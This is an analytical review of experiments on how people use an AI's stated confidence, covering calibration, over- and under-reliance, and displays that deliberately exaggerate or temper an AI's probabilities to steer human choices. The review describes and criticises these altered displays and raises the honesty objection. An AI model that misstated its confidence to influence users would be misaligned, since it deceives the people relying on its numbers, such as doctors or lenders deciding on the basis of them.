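When people disagree with an AI, they have to judge whose answer is more likely to be right. To do this well, they need to know how often the AI is right when it states a given confidence, and how often they themselves are right when they feel as sure as they do. Several experiments have found that people make worse decisions when an AI overstates or understates its confidence. But even when the AI is calibrated, people often don't get the full benefit.

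### How overstated confidence leads to a worse answer

Suppose half of the cells in a set are blasts, and a calibrated person gives one cell a 70% probability of being a blast. The AI then predicts "non-blast" with a confidence of 80%. If the two make independent errors among cells of the same type, the person can multiply the odds of blast, which are 7 to 3 from their own judgment and 1 to 4 from the AI's:

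7/3 × 1/4 = 7/12

Odds of 7 to 12 are a probability of 37%. The person should switch to "non-blast", which will be right 63% of the time.

Now suppose the AI is right only 60% of the time when it states 80%. The true odds of blast are then 7/3 × 2/3 = 14/9, a probability of 61%. Someone who believes the 80% still switches, replacing an answer that is right 61% of the time with one that is right 39% of the time. If the AI had stated 60%, they would have kept their own answer.

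Understated confidence causes the opposite mistake. If the AI is right 80% of the time but states 60%, the person keeps "blast", which is right only 37% of the time. An error does no harm if the person still makes the better choice, as when the AI states 95% but is right 80% of the time and the person switches.

### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Appropriate reliance means accepting an AI's correct answers and rejecting its wrong ones. Over-reliance is accepting a wrong answer, and under-reliance is rejecting a correct one. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024) use these definitions in *Are You Really Sure?*, but note that other researchers check only whether people follow the AI more often when its confidence is high. People can do that consistently without becoming more accurate.

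Definitions based on outcomes also count some good decisions as over-reliance. Switching because of a calibrated 80% is the best decision available, but 37% of these switches turn out to be wrong. People can't reduce the over-reliance rate to zero without also giving up good decisions. The rates are therefore most useful for comparing groups that see the same AI answers.

### An AI that is too confident or not confident enough

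*Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) compared calibrated and miscalibrated AI confidence in two online experiments with 126 people each. Participants judged whether a photograph showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. They gave a first answer, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and then gave a final answer. Without help, people were right about 65% of the time on these photographs.

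The AI was a script that gave the right answer for 70% of the photographs in every group. Its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. Participants practised on ten photographs, answered a survey, and then judged 30 more without learning whether they were right.

In the first experiment, participants received no help in judging the AI. In the second, the researchers told participants beforehand whether the AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident, and showed them how accurate they and the AI had been during practice.

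| Experiment | AI's average confidence | Adoption of AI's answer | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without help | 60% | 40.5% | 29.6% | 83.3% | 6.5 points |
| | 70% | 57.0% | 28.2% | 73.0% | 11.9 points |
| | 80% | 69.6% | 41.3% | 73.2% | 7.2 points |
| With help | 60% | 44.9% | 32.1% | 80.3% | 7.0 points |
| | 70% | 58.8% | 29.1% | 72.7% | 12.5 points |
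| | 80% | 46.1% | 31.6% | 80.4% | 8.0 points |

In the first experiment, people adopted the AI's answer more often the more confident it was. The overconfident AI led them to adopt more wrong answers, and the underconfident one led them to pass up right ones. People were about 5 points less accurate with either of these than with the AI whose average confidence matched its accuracy.

The under-reliance rates must include correct advice that participants already agreed with, so they overstate how often people rejected correct advice. A participant who ended up wrong on 73% of the 21 photographs that the AI got right could be right on at most half of all 30. The number of switches is a clearer measure. On average, participants switched to a correct AI answer 5.7 times with the calibrated AI and 3.5 times with the underconfident one.

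Most people did not recognize the miscalibration. Only 12 of the 42 people with the underconfident AI and 11 of the 42 with the overconfident one described it correctly, fewer than the 14 expected in each group if people had picked one of the three descriptions at random. This is not surprising, since they had seen only ten photographs and never learned the right answers.

In the second experiment, about three-quarters of the people in these groups described the AI correctly. Over-reliance on the overconfident AI was 10 points lower than in the first experiment, but under-reliance was 7 points higher, and the gain in accuracy was about the same. The warning apparently made people distrust the AI without helping them correct its numbers. They rated their trust in its predictions at 4.4 out of 7, compared with 5.0 in the calibrated group, although the two AIs were equally accurate. People also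 distrusted the underconfident AI, even though the explanation included the example of an AI that gives a 70% probability and is right 90% of the time.

The AI that Li and colleagues call well calibrated had an average confidence that matched its accuracy, but the two may not have matched at each confidence level. Its confidence was also between that of the other AIs, so people may have done best with it because its confidence was moderate rather than because it was calibrated. Testing this would require varying the AI's accuracy as well as its confidence.

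### Confidence that is right or wrong case by case

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues varied the AI's confidence within a single session. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. The simulated AI got half of the puzzles right and labelled its confidence as high, medium or low. People in a pilot study had solved only about 26% alone.

The researchers called a puzzle calibrated if the AI was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence, and miscalibrated if it was wrong with high confidence or right with low confidence. Eight puzzles were calibrated and seven were miscalibrated. The AI had medium confidence on the other five.

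Seeing the AI's answer raised people's accuracy by 20 points in the calibrated cases (95% interval 18 to 23) and by 2 points in the miscalibrated ones (0 to 4). Appropriate reliance, the share of cases in which people responded well to the AI, was 0.47 in the calibrated cases and 0.25 in the miscalibrated ones. This score also counts justified changes in confidence when the person and the AI agreed.

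Fregosi and colleagues measured how people who started with a wrong answer responded to correct advice. The ratio of keeping the answer to switching was 6.29 in the miscalibrated cases and 0.54 in the calibrated ones, so switching was more common only in the calibrated cases. For people who started with the right answer and saw wrong advice, a similar measure was 0.46 in the miscalibrated cases and 0.14 in the calibrated ones. Most of these people kept their answer, even when the AI was highly confident.

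These results show that people follow confident advice and discount hesitant advice, but they don't show a separate effect of calibration. Correct advice counts as calibrated only when its confidence is high, so calibrated correct advice and confident correct advice are the same cases. Grouping the first measure by confidence label rather than by calibration gives almost the same values, 5.96 for low confidence and 0.53 for high.

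The researchers also found that participants rated the advice as slightly more useful in the calibrated cases (2.21 against 2.09 on a four-point scale). They suggest that people sensed the match between confidence and correctness. But participants rated high-confidence advice 2.48 and low-confidence advice 1.87, so a somewhat larger share of high-confidence advice among the calibrated cases could explain the difference. Each puzzle appeared in only one condition, so some of the effects may come from the puzzles.

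This case-by-case definition also differs from calibration as measured by expected calibration error (ECE). If a perfectly calibrated AI gives a hundred answers with 80% confidence in each, 20 will be wrong, and those 20 would count as miscalibrated in this experiment.

### Can the AI's confidence separate right answers from wrong ones?

The puzzle experiment comes closer to testing metacognitive sensitivity, which is how well an AI's confidence distinguishes its correct answers from its wrong ones. Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, measure it as the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 means confidence carries no information about correctness, and 1 means perfect separation. The C-statistic works the same way, but compares positive with negative cases.

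A calibrated AI that states 70% every time has a sensitivity of only 0.5, so its users cannot tell when to overrule it.

To see what sensitivity is worth, let a be the AI's accuracy and h the person's. The person accepts the AI's answer when its confidence is above some cutoff. Let R be the share of the AI's correct answers that fall below the cutoff, and W the share of its wrong answers that do. If the person is equally accurate on both sides of the cutoff, then

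final accuracy = a(1 − R) + h[aR + (1 − a)W]

The first term comes from the AI's correct answers that the person accepts, and the second from the cases the person decides alone. The best cutoff is the confidence at which the AI and the person are equally likely to be right.

If the AI's confidence carries no information, R equals W, and the person can do no better than always follow whichever of them is more accurate. If the confidence perfectly separates the AI's right answers from its wrong ones, R is 0 and W is 1, so final accuracy is a + h(1 − a). A person and an AI that are each right 55% of the time could then reach 80% together. With an AI that is 66% accurate but whose confidence is uninformative, the same person could reach only 66%.

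Li and Steyvers tested this with 110 people, who watched short animations of coloured dots and said which of four colours was the most common. They answered, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and could then revise their answer. Each of the five groups had a different AI. The last column shows what Li and Steyvers's model predicts for a person who is right 55% of the time and equally sure on every trial.

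| AI's accuracy | AI's sensitivity | Accuracy before advice | Accuracy after advice | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% | 66% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% | 71% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% | 76% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% | 82% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% | 77% |

In the third row, for example, the best cutoff rejects 13% of the AI's correct answers and 73% of its wrong ones. The formula then gives a final accuracy of 76%, slightly higher than participants achieved.

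With the AI's accuracy fixed at 66%, participants' final accuracy rose from 67% to 78% as sensitivity increased. The least accurate AI helped participants more than three of the others did, because participants could tell when to ignore it. The differences were statistically significant, though each group had only 21 to 23 people.

Participants in this experiment saw the right answer after each of 100 trials, so they could learn how far to trust the AI's confidence, which many users of real systems can't do. Developers may also rarely have to choose between accuracy and sensitivity. Li and Steyvers found a correlation of 0.84 between the two on a reading-comprehension test across 102 variants of older language models, such as Llama 2.

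### When a calibrated AI is out of step with the person

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, test an argument from their earlier theoretical work that even perfectly calibrated AI confidence may not lead people to the best decisions. They assume that people become more willing to choose an answer as their own confidence in it or the AI's rises. This seemingly rational behavior leads to the best decisions only if the answer also becomes more likely to be right.

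Suppose an AI gives a 60% probability that the next card from a pile is red. It gives this estimate for two equally common kinds of pile, one with 80% red cards and one with 40%, so it is calibrated. Before guessing, a person sees a small, misleading sample of cards from the pile. The sample is mostly black if the pile is 80% red and mostly red if the pile is 40% red.

The best rule is then to guess the opposite of the color the sample suggests, which is right 70% of the time. Nobody would do that without knowing how the sample is misleading. A person who responds to the evidence in the usual direction can do no better than guess red every time, which is right 60% of the time.

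Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez measure this problem by the maximum alignment error:

max [P(Y = 1 | a, h) − P(Y = 1 | a′, h′)], where a ≤ a′ and h ≤ h′

Y = 1 means the card is red, and a and h are the AI's and the person's confidence that it is red. The error is the largest drop in the true frequency of red from one situation to another where neither confidence is lower. In the example, it is 0.80 − 0.40 = 0.40. Human-aligned calibration requires that the chance of red never drops when either confidence rises and neither falls.

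Their experiment turned this example into a game of 24 rounds. Participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65, guessed the colour of a card drawn at random, and stated their confidence that it was red. They then saw the AI's probability and could change their guess. They won a point, worth £0.12, for each correct final guess and lost a point for each wrong one.

Three groups of about 100 people had the same AI, which was perfectly calibrated by design. Only the cards that participants saw differed:

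- In the first group, they were a random sample of the pile, and the alignment error was 0.06.
- In the second, the sample exaggerated the difference between the pile and the AI's estimate, and the error was 0.10.
- In the third, the sample pulled people's impressions towards the AI's estimate, and the error was 0.20.

When participants' first guess was the less likely colour, those in the first two groups switched to the more likely one at least 15 percentage points more often than those in the third. Yet the AI's measured ECE was lowest in the third group, at 0.036, compared with 0.055 and 0.090 in the other two. These values differ from zero only because of chance and rounding, and they did not indicate which group would benefit most from the AI.

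The theory probably does not explain most of the 15-point difference. The researchers calculated that the best accuracy a person could achieve while responding to both probabilities in the usual direction was almost the same in all three groups. A simpler explanation is that the misleading samples in the third group led people to make the same mistakes as the AI, so the AI rarely contradicted a bad first guess. The researchers did find fewer disagreements between people and the AI in that group.

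A fourth group provides a cleaner test because its cards misled people in the same way as the third group's, and only the AI's probabilities differed. The researchers used the answers of 302 additional people to recalibrate the AI separately for each of four levels of the person's own confidence, a form of multicalibration. This reduced the alignment error from 0.20 to 0.12. Participants' final choice was the better colour about 2 percentage points more often, whether or not it had been their first choice, although the evidence was strong only when it had been. Better alignment helped, but much less than the comparison of the first three groups suggests.

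### People's own ability and calibration

A calibrated AI may not help people who misjudge their own accuracy. Suppose the person in the first example is right only 70% of the time when they state 90% for "blast". If the AI predicts "non-blast" with a calibrated 80%, the person calculates odds of 9/1 × 1/4, or a 69% probability of blast, and keeps their answer. Using their actual accuracy gives odds of 7/3 × 1/4, so that answer is right only 37% of the time.

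In *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI* (Caplin, Deming and colleagues, 2024), 732 people looked at 160 photographs and stated the probability that each person shown was over 21. A randomly chosen 493 of them saw a calibrated AI's probabilities for half of the photographs. The AI was more accurate than about 94% of people working alone, and participants knew that it was better than the average person but worse than the best.

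The AI raised people's accuracy by 6.9 percentage points, from about 65.5%. People with lower ability gained more, and so did people whose average confidence was closer to their accuracy. Among people of equal ability, those who were one standard deviation better calibrated gained about 1.4 points more. People with low ability and good calibration gained almost 10 points, while the same estimates imply a gain of less than 3 points for people with high ability and poor calibration.

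Overconfidence did more harm when the AI was right, as in the example above, and underconfidence did more harm when it was wrong. Almost 80% of participants were overconfident when working alone. Even with the AI's help, 68% were less accurate than if they had simply copied its answers.

Caplin and colleagues randomly assigned access to the AI but not calibration, so another trait of well-calibrated people could explain their larger gains. General intelligence might be that trait, but controlling for scores on a test of it hardly changed the result. They estimate that the AI narrowed the gap in accuracy between stronger and weaker participants by 34%, and would have narrowed it by 61% if everyone had been perfectly calibrated. The 61% figure assumes that training people to be calibrated would bring the same benefit as being calibrated already.

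Ma and colleagues tried such training in a task where people predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. They first had 94 people make 20 predictions with the help of an AI. The AI was right in 60% of the cases where its confidence averaged 60%, and in 90% of those where it averaged 90%. Half of the participants saw only the AI's answers, and the rest also saw its confidence. Seeing the confidence reduced over-reliance but increased under-reliance, and it did not significantly change participants' accuracy.

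People with a higher ECE in their own predictions showed more of both kinds of inappropriate reliance, with correlations of 0.34 and 0.40. Some of this may reflect ability, because the measures count every wrong final answer as over-reliance if the AI was wrong and as under-reliance if the AI was right. Less accurate people therefore score worse on both, even if they ignore the AI. An ECE based on 20 predictions also contains a lot of chance error.

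In a second study, 241 people made predictions without an AI, and Ma and colleagues compared three ways of improving their calibration:

- Thinking of reasons why their answer might be wrong lowered ECE, but people found it demanding.
- Betting coins on their answers did not lower ECE significantly.
- Practising with the correct answers and a reliability diagram of their own confidence lowered ECE without making the task less pleasant.

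In the third study, 57 people received the last kind of training before working with the AI, and 60 received none. When the trained group disagreed with the AI, they more often chose whichever answer had the higher confidence, their own or the AI's. They rejected fewer of the AI's correct answers and were more accurate overall, but accepted its wrong answers about as often as the untrained group. The training probably also taught them about incomes, since it had raised accuracy even without an AI, so better calibration may not explain all of the improvement.

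### Why the studies seem to disagree

Across the experiments, people followed an AI more readily when it stated higher confidence. This is why misleading confidence reduced accuracy in the photograph experiment and confident mistakes were so harmful in the puzzle experiment. Stated confidence also helped most, across the experiments, when people could use it to tell which answers to doubt.

The studies seem to disagree about whether showing calibrated confidence is useful, partly because they compare it with different things. The photograph experiment compared calibrated confidence with miscalibrated confidence and found a clear benefit. The first income study compared it with no confidence at all and found no significant gain in accuracy. These results are compatible if miscalibrated confidence hurts decisions more than calibrated confidence helps them.

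People can also change how much they rely on an AI without becoming more accurate. They accepted fewer wrong answers but rejected more correct ones, both in the income study and after being warned about an overconfident AI. Measuring only over-reliance would have made both results look like improvements.

Trust ratings are a poor substitute for measuring people's behaviour or accuracy. In the first photograph experiment, trust did not differ significantly between the three groups, although their behaviour and accuracy did. In the second, people lost trust in the AI's predictions even though its accuracy had not changed.

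All of these experiments measured decisions people made after seeing the AI's answer. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration*, the cautious display improved novices' own calibration in a later test without the AI. People can therefore make worse decisions while using an underconfident AI, yet learn from it to be less certain when they judge alone.

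## Can it help to show people altered probabilities?

People often reject correct advice from an AI that is more accurate than they are, even when its confidence is calibrated. A designer could display more certainty than the AI's accuracy supports so that people follow it more often. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration*, the display that helped novices judge alone instead showed less certainty than the AI's accuracy supported.

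### Making advice more certain

In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) used four tasks of 32 questions, each with two possible answers. Participants judged which period a painting came from, which city a photograph showed, whether an online comment was sarcastic, and how much a person earned. They answered on a slider, saw the AI's answer marked on the same slider, and could then change their own answer. They did not learn which answers were right.

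In a first round, 49 to 79 people per task saw unaltered advice.

| Task | People alone | People after advice | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paintings | 63.7% | 75.5% | 90.1% |
| Cities | 70.7% | 77.1% | 87.5% |
| Sarcasm | 72.7% | 76.1% | 78.1% |
| Incomes | 70.1% | 73.6% | 78.1% |

People changed their answers in only about half the cases, and on every task they ended up less accurate than the AI. For paintings, copying the AI would have raised their accuracy by another 15 points.

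Vodrahalli and colleagues used these data to build a model of how people take advice. The first stage predicts whether a person will move the slider, and the second predicts how far. Each stage is a small neural network that uses the person's confidence, the AI's confidence, whether the two agree, and personal details such as age and education. The model predicts the largest movements when the AI confidently contradicts the person.

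The researchers then looked for a better way to display the advice. If A is the log-odds of the AI's original probability, the displayed probability is

1 / (1 + e^(−s(α|A| + β)))

where s is 1 if A is positive and −1 if it is negative. With α = 1 and β = 0, the probability stays the same. A larger α stretches the log-odds, like the slope of the linear-in-log-odds (LLO) model. But β works differently from the LLO intercept. It pushes every probability away from 50%, so it sets a minimum level of confidence and never changes the recommended answer.

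Stanford HAI's *"Worse" AI Counterintuitively Enhances Human Decision Making and Performance* (2022), an article from the researchers' university, gives the example of 70% displayed as 80%. With α = 1, this requires a β of about 0.54, which would also raise 51% to 64% and 90% to 94%.

To choose α and β, the researchers minimized the log-loss that their model predicted for people's final answers. If a is the probability that a person moves the slider, the expected loss on a question is

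(1 − a) × loss of the first answer + a × loss of the revised answer

Mild advice is of little use if people ignore it. More certain advice makes people more likely to change their answers, which helps when the AI is right. It also moves their answers further toward the AI's, which does more harm when the AI is wrong. The best β turned out to be large, so the altered display gave a clear recommendation even when the original probability was only slightly above or below 50%.

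In the main experiment, 50 new participants per task were randomly given either the original or the altered advice. Accuracy rose more with the altered advice on nearly all the tasks, and Stanford HAI puts the advantage at about 2 to 6 percentage points. The researchers then tested the same function, without refitting it, on 100 people in the United Kingdom. The advantage was 8.5 points for paintings and 1.7 points for cities. The accuracy gain was statistically significant when they combined the data from both countries (p = 0.009), although each task had only about 25 people per group in each country.

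People's confidence in the correct answer also rose, but this is weaker evidence of better judgment. The measure averages people's confidence, counting it as positive when their answer is right and negative when it is wrong. This is not a proper scoring rule, and it rewards exaggerated confidence. The Brier score would show whether people's final probabilities had improved.

### Why exaggeration helped here

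The altered advice probably helped because the AI was much more accurate than the participants on the tasks with the largest gains. In the earlier photograph experiment by Li, Yang and colleagues, where overconfidence reduced accuracy, the AI was right 70% of the time and people alone were right about 65% of the time. When the gap is that small, following the AI more often brings little benefit, and its confidence matters more for deciding when to follow it.

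Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, analyzed a larger set of answers to the same four tasks. They used the C-statistic to measure how well probabilities separated the two possible answers. For paintings, the AI scored 0.87, while people scored 0.73 before advice and 0.82 after it. For incomes, the AI and people with advice both scored 0.80. So people had more to gain from following the AI on paintings than on incomes.

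What participants were told about the AI may also have contributed. Vodrahalli and colleagues told them it was about 80% accurate, but it was right on 90% of the paintings. Exaggerated confidence may have partly made up for this understatement.

A further test with 100 people and the paintings suggests that the exact probabilities mattered little. Two of the four groups saw the same confidence for every answer, so they couldn't use it to tell which answers to doubt. One of these groups saw a confidence halfway from the middle of the slider to its end, and the other saw one almost at the end. After the researchers adjusted for differences in people's first answers, accuracy rose by 26.5 points with the halfway display, 29.1 with the near-end display, 28.5 with the fitted function and 19.0 with the original advice. Without the adjustment, the gains were 17, 11, 13 and 10 points, in the same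 order. Groups of 23 to 28 people are too small to rank the three altered displays, but accuracy rose more with each of them than with the original advice.

Whether the display should exaggerate the AI's confidence depends on whether the person overvalues or undervalues their own judgment. Suppose someone overvalues it and switches only when the AI's confidence is more than 10 points above theirs. They give a cell a 70% probability of being a blast, and the AI predicts "non-blast" with 78% confidence. If both are calibrated and make independent errors, the probability of blast is only 40%, but the person keeps their answer because the gap is only 8 points. Displaying 81% would make them switch. For someone who undervalues their own judgment, the display should understate the AI's confidence. Using simplified models of behaviour, Vodrahalli and colleagues also find that the best display is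 overconfident for some people and underconfident for others.

### Was the original advice calibrated?

For the "AI" in these experiments, Vodrahalli and colleagues used the average answers of earlier participants who had worked without advice, rather than a trained classifier. They report an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.074 for these averages and call them roughly calibrated.

The ECE of 0.074 comes from only 128 questions. With that many questions and evenly spread probabilities, a perfectly calibrated source would have an average ECE of about 0.06 with five bins and 0.09 with ten. The result is therefore compatible with perfect calibration, but also with moderate errors. We also can't tell from it whether the averages were too cautious or too certain.

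There are two reasons to suspect that the advice was underconfident. First, averaging the forecasts of people with different information pulls the result toward the middle, although individual overconfidence works against this. Second, the advice's average confidence, counted as negative for wrong answers, was similar on all four tasks, while its accuracy ranged from 78% to 90%. Compared with the other two tasks, the advice was therefore probably less confident relative to its accuracy on paintings and cities, where altering it helped most.

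If the original advice was underconfident, the alteration may have brought some of the probabilities closer to the truth. The experiments would still show that more certain advice helped, but they would be weaker evidence for the paper's claim that miscalibrated advice can beat calibrated advice. Comparing the accuracy and average confidence of both displays on each task would help show whether this happened.

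### Adjusting for how people weigh chances

Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, started from a trained network and recalibrated it before altering its probabilities. Their adjustment comes from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people choose between risky options. According to this theory, people act as if small probabilities were larger than they are and large ones smaller. The standard formula for the weight a person gives to a probability p is

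w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

A γ of 1 means that people perceive probabilities exactly as stated. Nizri and colleagues used 0.71, an international survey's estimate for people in the United States. To get people to perceive the intended probability, they displayed the number whose perceived value equals it. The formula has no simple inverse, so they used an approximation that replaces each γ inside the brackets and in the numerator with 1/γ.

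| Calibrated probability | How it feels if displayed unchanged | Adjusted display |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17% | 5% |
| 30% | 33% | 26% |
| 50% | 46% | 56% |
| 70% | 60% | 85% |
| 90% | 79% | 99.8% |

The adjustment makes most probabilities more extreme, as in the experiments with the four tasks. But the approximation is too high near the top of the scale. The exact inverse of 90% is 97%, and the approximation exceeds 100% for calibrated probabilities above about 91%. Nizri and colleagues report an average error of less than one percentage point, but that average includes the lower half of the scale, where the formula is very accurate.

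They tested the adjustment in two experiments, each with 20 cases per person:

- In the rain experiment, 150 people saw the probability of rain for a day on which they had planned an outdoor activity. They rated how likely they were to cancel it, from 1 to 5, and then learned whether it had rained.
- In the loan experiment, 175 people read about a borrower and rated how likely they were to approve the loan. They then saw the predicted probability of repayment, could change their rating, and learned whether the borrower had repaid. Good decisions earned them a small bonus.

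Each person saw one of five displays: the network's original probabilities, its recalibrated probabilities, an adjusted version of either, or a control. Recalibration lowered the network's ECE from 0.089 to 0.008 for rain and from 0.064 to 0.006 for loans.

Nizri and colleagues measured the correlation between each person's ratings and the displayed probabilities. Recalibration alone made almost no difference. The correlation was highest when the network was both recalibrated and adjusted. This advantage was statistically significant in every comparison except the one with the adjusted but uncalibrated network in the loan experiment. In the shorter conference version, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2026) claim a significant advantage only over displays without the adjustment.

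The adjustment did not change how much people said they trusted the network. Only the control group reported lower trust. That group saw probabilities like those in the recalibrated and adjusted display, but the researchers chose the outcomes at random, so rain was no more likely after a 95% forecast than after a 5% forecast. The correlation between the group's ratings and the probabilities fell significantly, evidently because people noticed that the predictions were failing and relied on them less.

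Nizri and colleagues conclude from this control that the benefit of the adjustment did not come solely from the displayed numbers. The control shows that people need to see predictions come true before they follow them closely. But outcomes were real for both the adjusted and the calibrated groups, so the control cannot explain why the adjusted display had a higher correlation than the calibrated one.

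A correlation can also rise without any change in decisions. Suppose the calibrated probabilities of rain on four days are 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, and a person who sees them gives ratings of 1, 1, 5 and 5. The correlation between the ratings and the displayed probabilities is 0.89. The adjustment changes the displayed probabilities to about 13%, 40%, 71% and 94%. If the person gives the same ratings, the correlation rises to 0.91 because the displayed probabilities are spaced differently. Correlating the ratings with the calibrated probabilities in every group would avoid this problem.

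People can also follow the displayed probabilities more closely without making better decisions. In the rain experiment, no rating was right or wrong, since people differ in how much they mind getting wet. The bonuses in the loan experiment could show whether decisions improved, but the reported average of $0.31 combines all five groups.

### Why deciding and learning may call for opposite changes

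People can benefit from an AI's accuracy by following it while it is present. If a novice who is right 70% of the time copies a network that is right 94% of the time, the novice's decisions will be 94% accurate, and 94% confidence in them is justified. Showing exaggerated probabilities can therefore improve the novice's decisions if it leads the novice to follow the network more often.

Without the network, the novice's accuracy returns to roughly its earlier level. Any extra confidence gained from the display is then unjustified, while greater caution suits someone who is right only 70% of the time. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* therefore suggests that the best display for working with an AI may be the opposite of the best one for learning from it.

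The evidence for this contrast comes from separate studies. Vodrahalli and colleagues did not test participants without the AI afterward, and the blood-cell experiment did not measure people's decisions with the network's help. The studies also don't show that an exaggerated display would damage later judgment. In the blood-cell experiment, the calibrated, very certain display neither improved novices' calibration nor measurably worsened it. A single experiment could test the contrast by showing people cautious, calibrated or exaggerated versions of the same predictions, then measuring their decisions with the AI and their calibration without it.

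### What a tempered display does to a decision

A tempered display deliberately moves a model's calibrated probabilities toward 50%. The simplest way is to multiply their log-odds by a number below 1, which reverses the kind of recalibration used in the blood-cell experiment. The cautious display in that experiment was equivalent to a tempered version of the calibrated one, although its caution was an unintended result of the network's training.

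Suppose a designer multiplies the log-odds by 0.4. A calibrated 97% has log-odds of 3.48, which become 1.39, so the display shows about 80%. If a false alarm does 0.9 units of harm and a miss does 0.1, a doctor should intervene only when the probability that a cell is a blast is above 90%. At 97%, intervening reduces the expected harm by 0.07 units per cell, but a doctor who takes the displayed 80% at face value won't intervene.

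The same thing happens for every cell with a calibrated probability between 90% and 99.6%. With a low cutoff, the doctor instead intervenes too often, as with any probabilities that are too close to 50%. Only decisions with a cutoff of exactly 50% are unaffected, because tempering never moves a probability across 50%.

Tempering preserves all the information in the original probability. A doctor who knows the factor can multiply the displayed log-odds by 2.5 to recover the original probability, or lower the 90% cutoff to 71% and make the same decisions. The harm comes from treating the displayed number as calibrated.

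The right amount of tempering for teaching might depend on the learner. If a network has 94% confidence in every answer, a tempering factor of 0.31 lowers the displayed confidence to 70%, which matches the novices' accuracy in the blood-cell experiment. If a learner's accuracy rose to 85%, the matching factor would be 0.63. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* proposes adapting displays to learners in this way, but its experiment did not test whether a closer match teaches better.

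### Can people learn to undo an alteration?

An altered display may stop working once people discover what its numbers mean. Li and Steyvers tested how fast people can learn this. Their 200 participants each watched moving coloured dots for a second, saw the AI's choice of the most common colour and its confidence, and judged whether the AI was right. They learned the answer after each of 50 trials. The colours were equally common, so participants could succeed only by learning what the AI's confidence meant.

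The AI was right half of the time in every group. Someone who made perfect use of its confidence could have correctly judged whether an answer was right 97% of the time. The table shows how often participants judged this correctly.

| AI's confidence | First 10 trials | Last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

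Participants accepted 62% of the overconfident AI's wrong answers at first, but only 19% by the end. At that point they accepted 92% of its right answers, so they had not simply become suspicious of everything.

In the reversed group, higher confidence meant that the AI was more likely to be wrong. Li and Steyvers counted participants as non-learners if their accuracy over the last 20 trials was 60% or less. By this standard, 44% of the reversed group failed to learn the scale, compared with fewer than 15% of each of the other groups. The non-learners mostly ended up ignoring the AI's confidence. People evidently find it easier to adjust for numbers that are too high or too low than to accept that a higher number means less certainty.

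Li and Steyvers explain the learning with a rule. After each trial, a person compares the outcome (1 if the AI was right, 0 if it was wrong) with the probability they had given the AI of being right. They use the difference to adjust both their general trust in the AI and the weight they give to its confidence. Suppose someone thinks an overconfident AI has a 90% chance of being right, and it turns out to be wrong. The error is −0.9, so with the average learning rate of 0.46 for such mistakes, their general trust falls by about 0.41 on the log-odds scale. Over the 50 trials, the accuracy that participants in this group attributed to the AI when it stated 50% confidence fell from about 65% to 13%.

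These results make it doubtful that exaggerated advice would keep helping for long when users can check the outcomes. Vodrahalli and colleagues gave no feedback on individual questions, and they acknowledge that people may adapt to altered advice. Nizri and colleagues did show outcomes, but only for 20 cases, and their participants had to learn about rain or repayment from forecasts that were often uncertain.

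Removing an alteration can also cause mistakes if people have learned to correct for it. Suppose doctors have learned that a displayed 80% means 97%. If a software update switches the display to calibrated probabilities, they may keep reading 80% as 97% and intervene when they should wait.

### Learning about the AI and learning about oneself

The experiment with coloured dots was unusually favourable to learning. The AI's confidence separated its right and wrong answers almost perfectly, feedback was immediate, and participants had no useful judgment of their own to combine with the AI's. In most real tasks, people have some evidence of their own, and they may learn the true answer late or never.

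Judging whether an AI is right is also a different skill from judging cases without it. People can learn what the AI's probabilities mean without learning how often their own answers are right. For example, a novice could learn to read the network's overly cautious 80% as 97% but, when working alone, still answer 95% for cells that are blasts only 65% of the time.

The novices in the blood-cell experiment knew the network's accuracy, so they could have compared it with the many moderate probabilities on the cautious display and worked out that the display was underconfident. Their own answers still became less extreme. They may not have made the comparison, or they may have used the display as an example of how to express doubt, whatever it implied about the network. If they used it as an example, learning to undo the alteration would not necessarily remove its value for teaching.

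### The honesty objection

The most obvious objection to altered probabilities is that they mislead people. If a calibrated 90% chance of rain is shown as 99.8%, the stated chance of a dry day falls from 10% to 0.2%, a fiftyfold difference. Someone deciding whether to insure an outdoor event would want the real figure. People also pass probabilities on to others. When a doctor explains a risk to a patient, an adjustment meant for the doctor may not suit the patient.

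An alteration that helps on average can harm people who do not need it. Nizri and colleagues used one value of γ for everybody, so someone who already took probabilities at face value saw a number that was wrong for them. Vodrahalli and colleagues also fitted a single function for all users.

Vodrahalli and colleagues accept that their AI can mislead the user. They write that they do not propose the method for practical use and wanted to show that designers should consider how people respond to advice. According to Stanford HAI, Zou also acknowledges that an overconfident AI could lead people into mistakes, but argues that some errors are inevitable because a fallible person makes the final decision, and that even calibrated advice cannot prevent them if people ignore it. This is a reason to judge a display by the decisions it leads to, but the complaint that users would object if they knew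 the numbers were false still stands.

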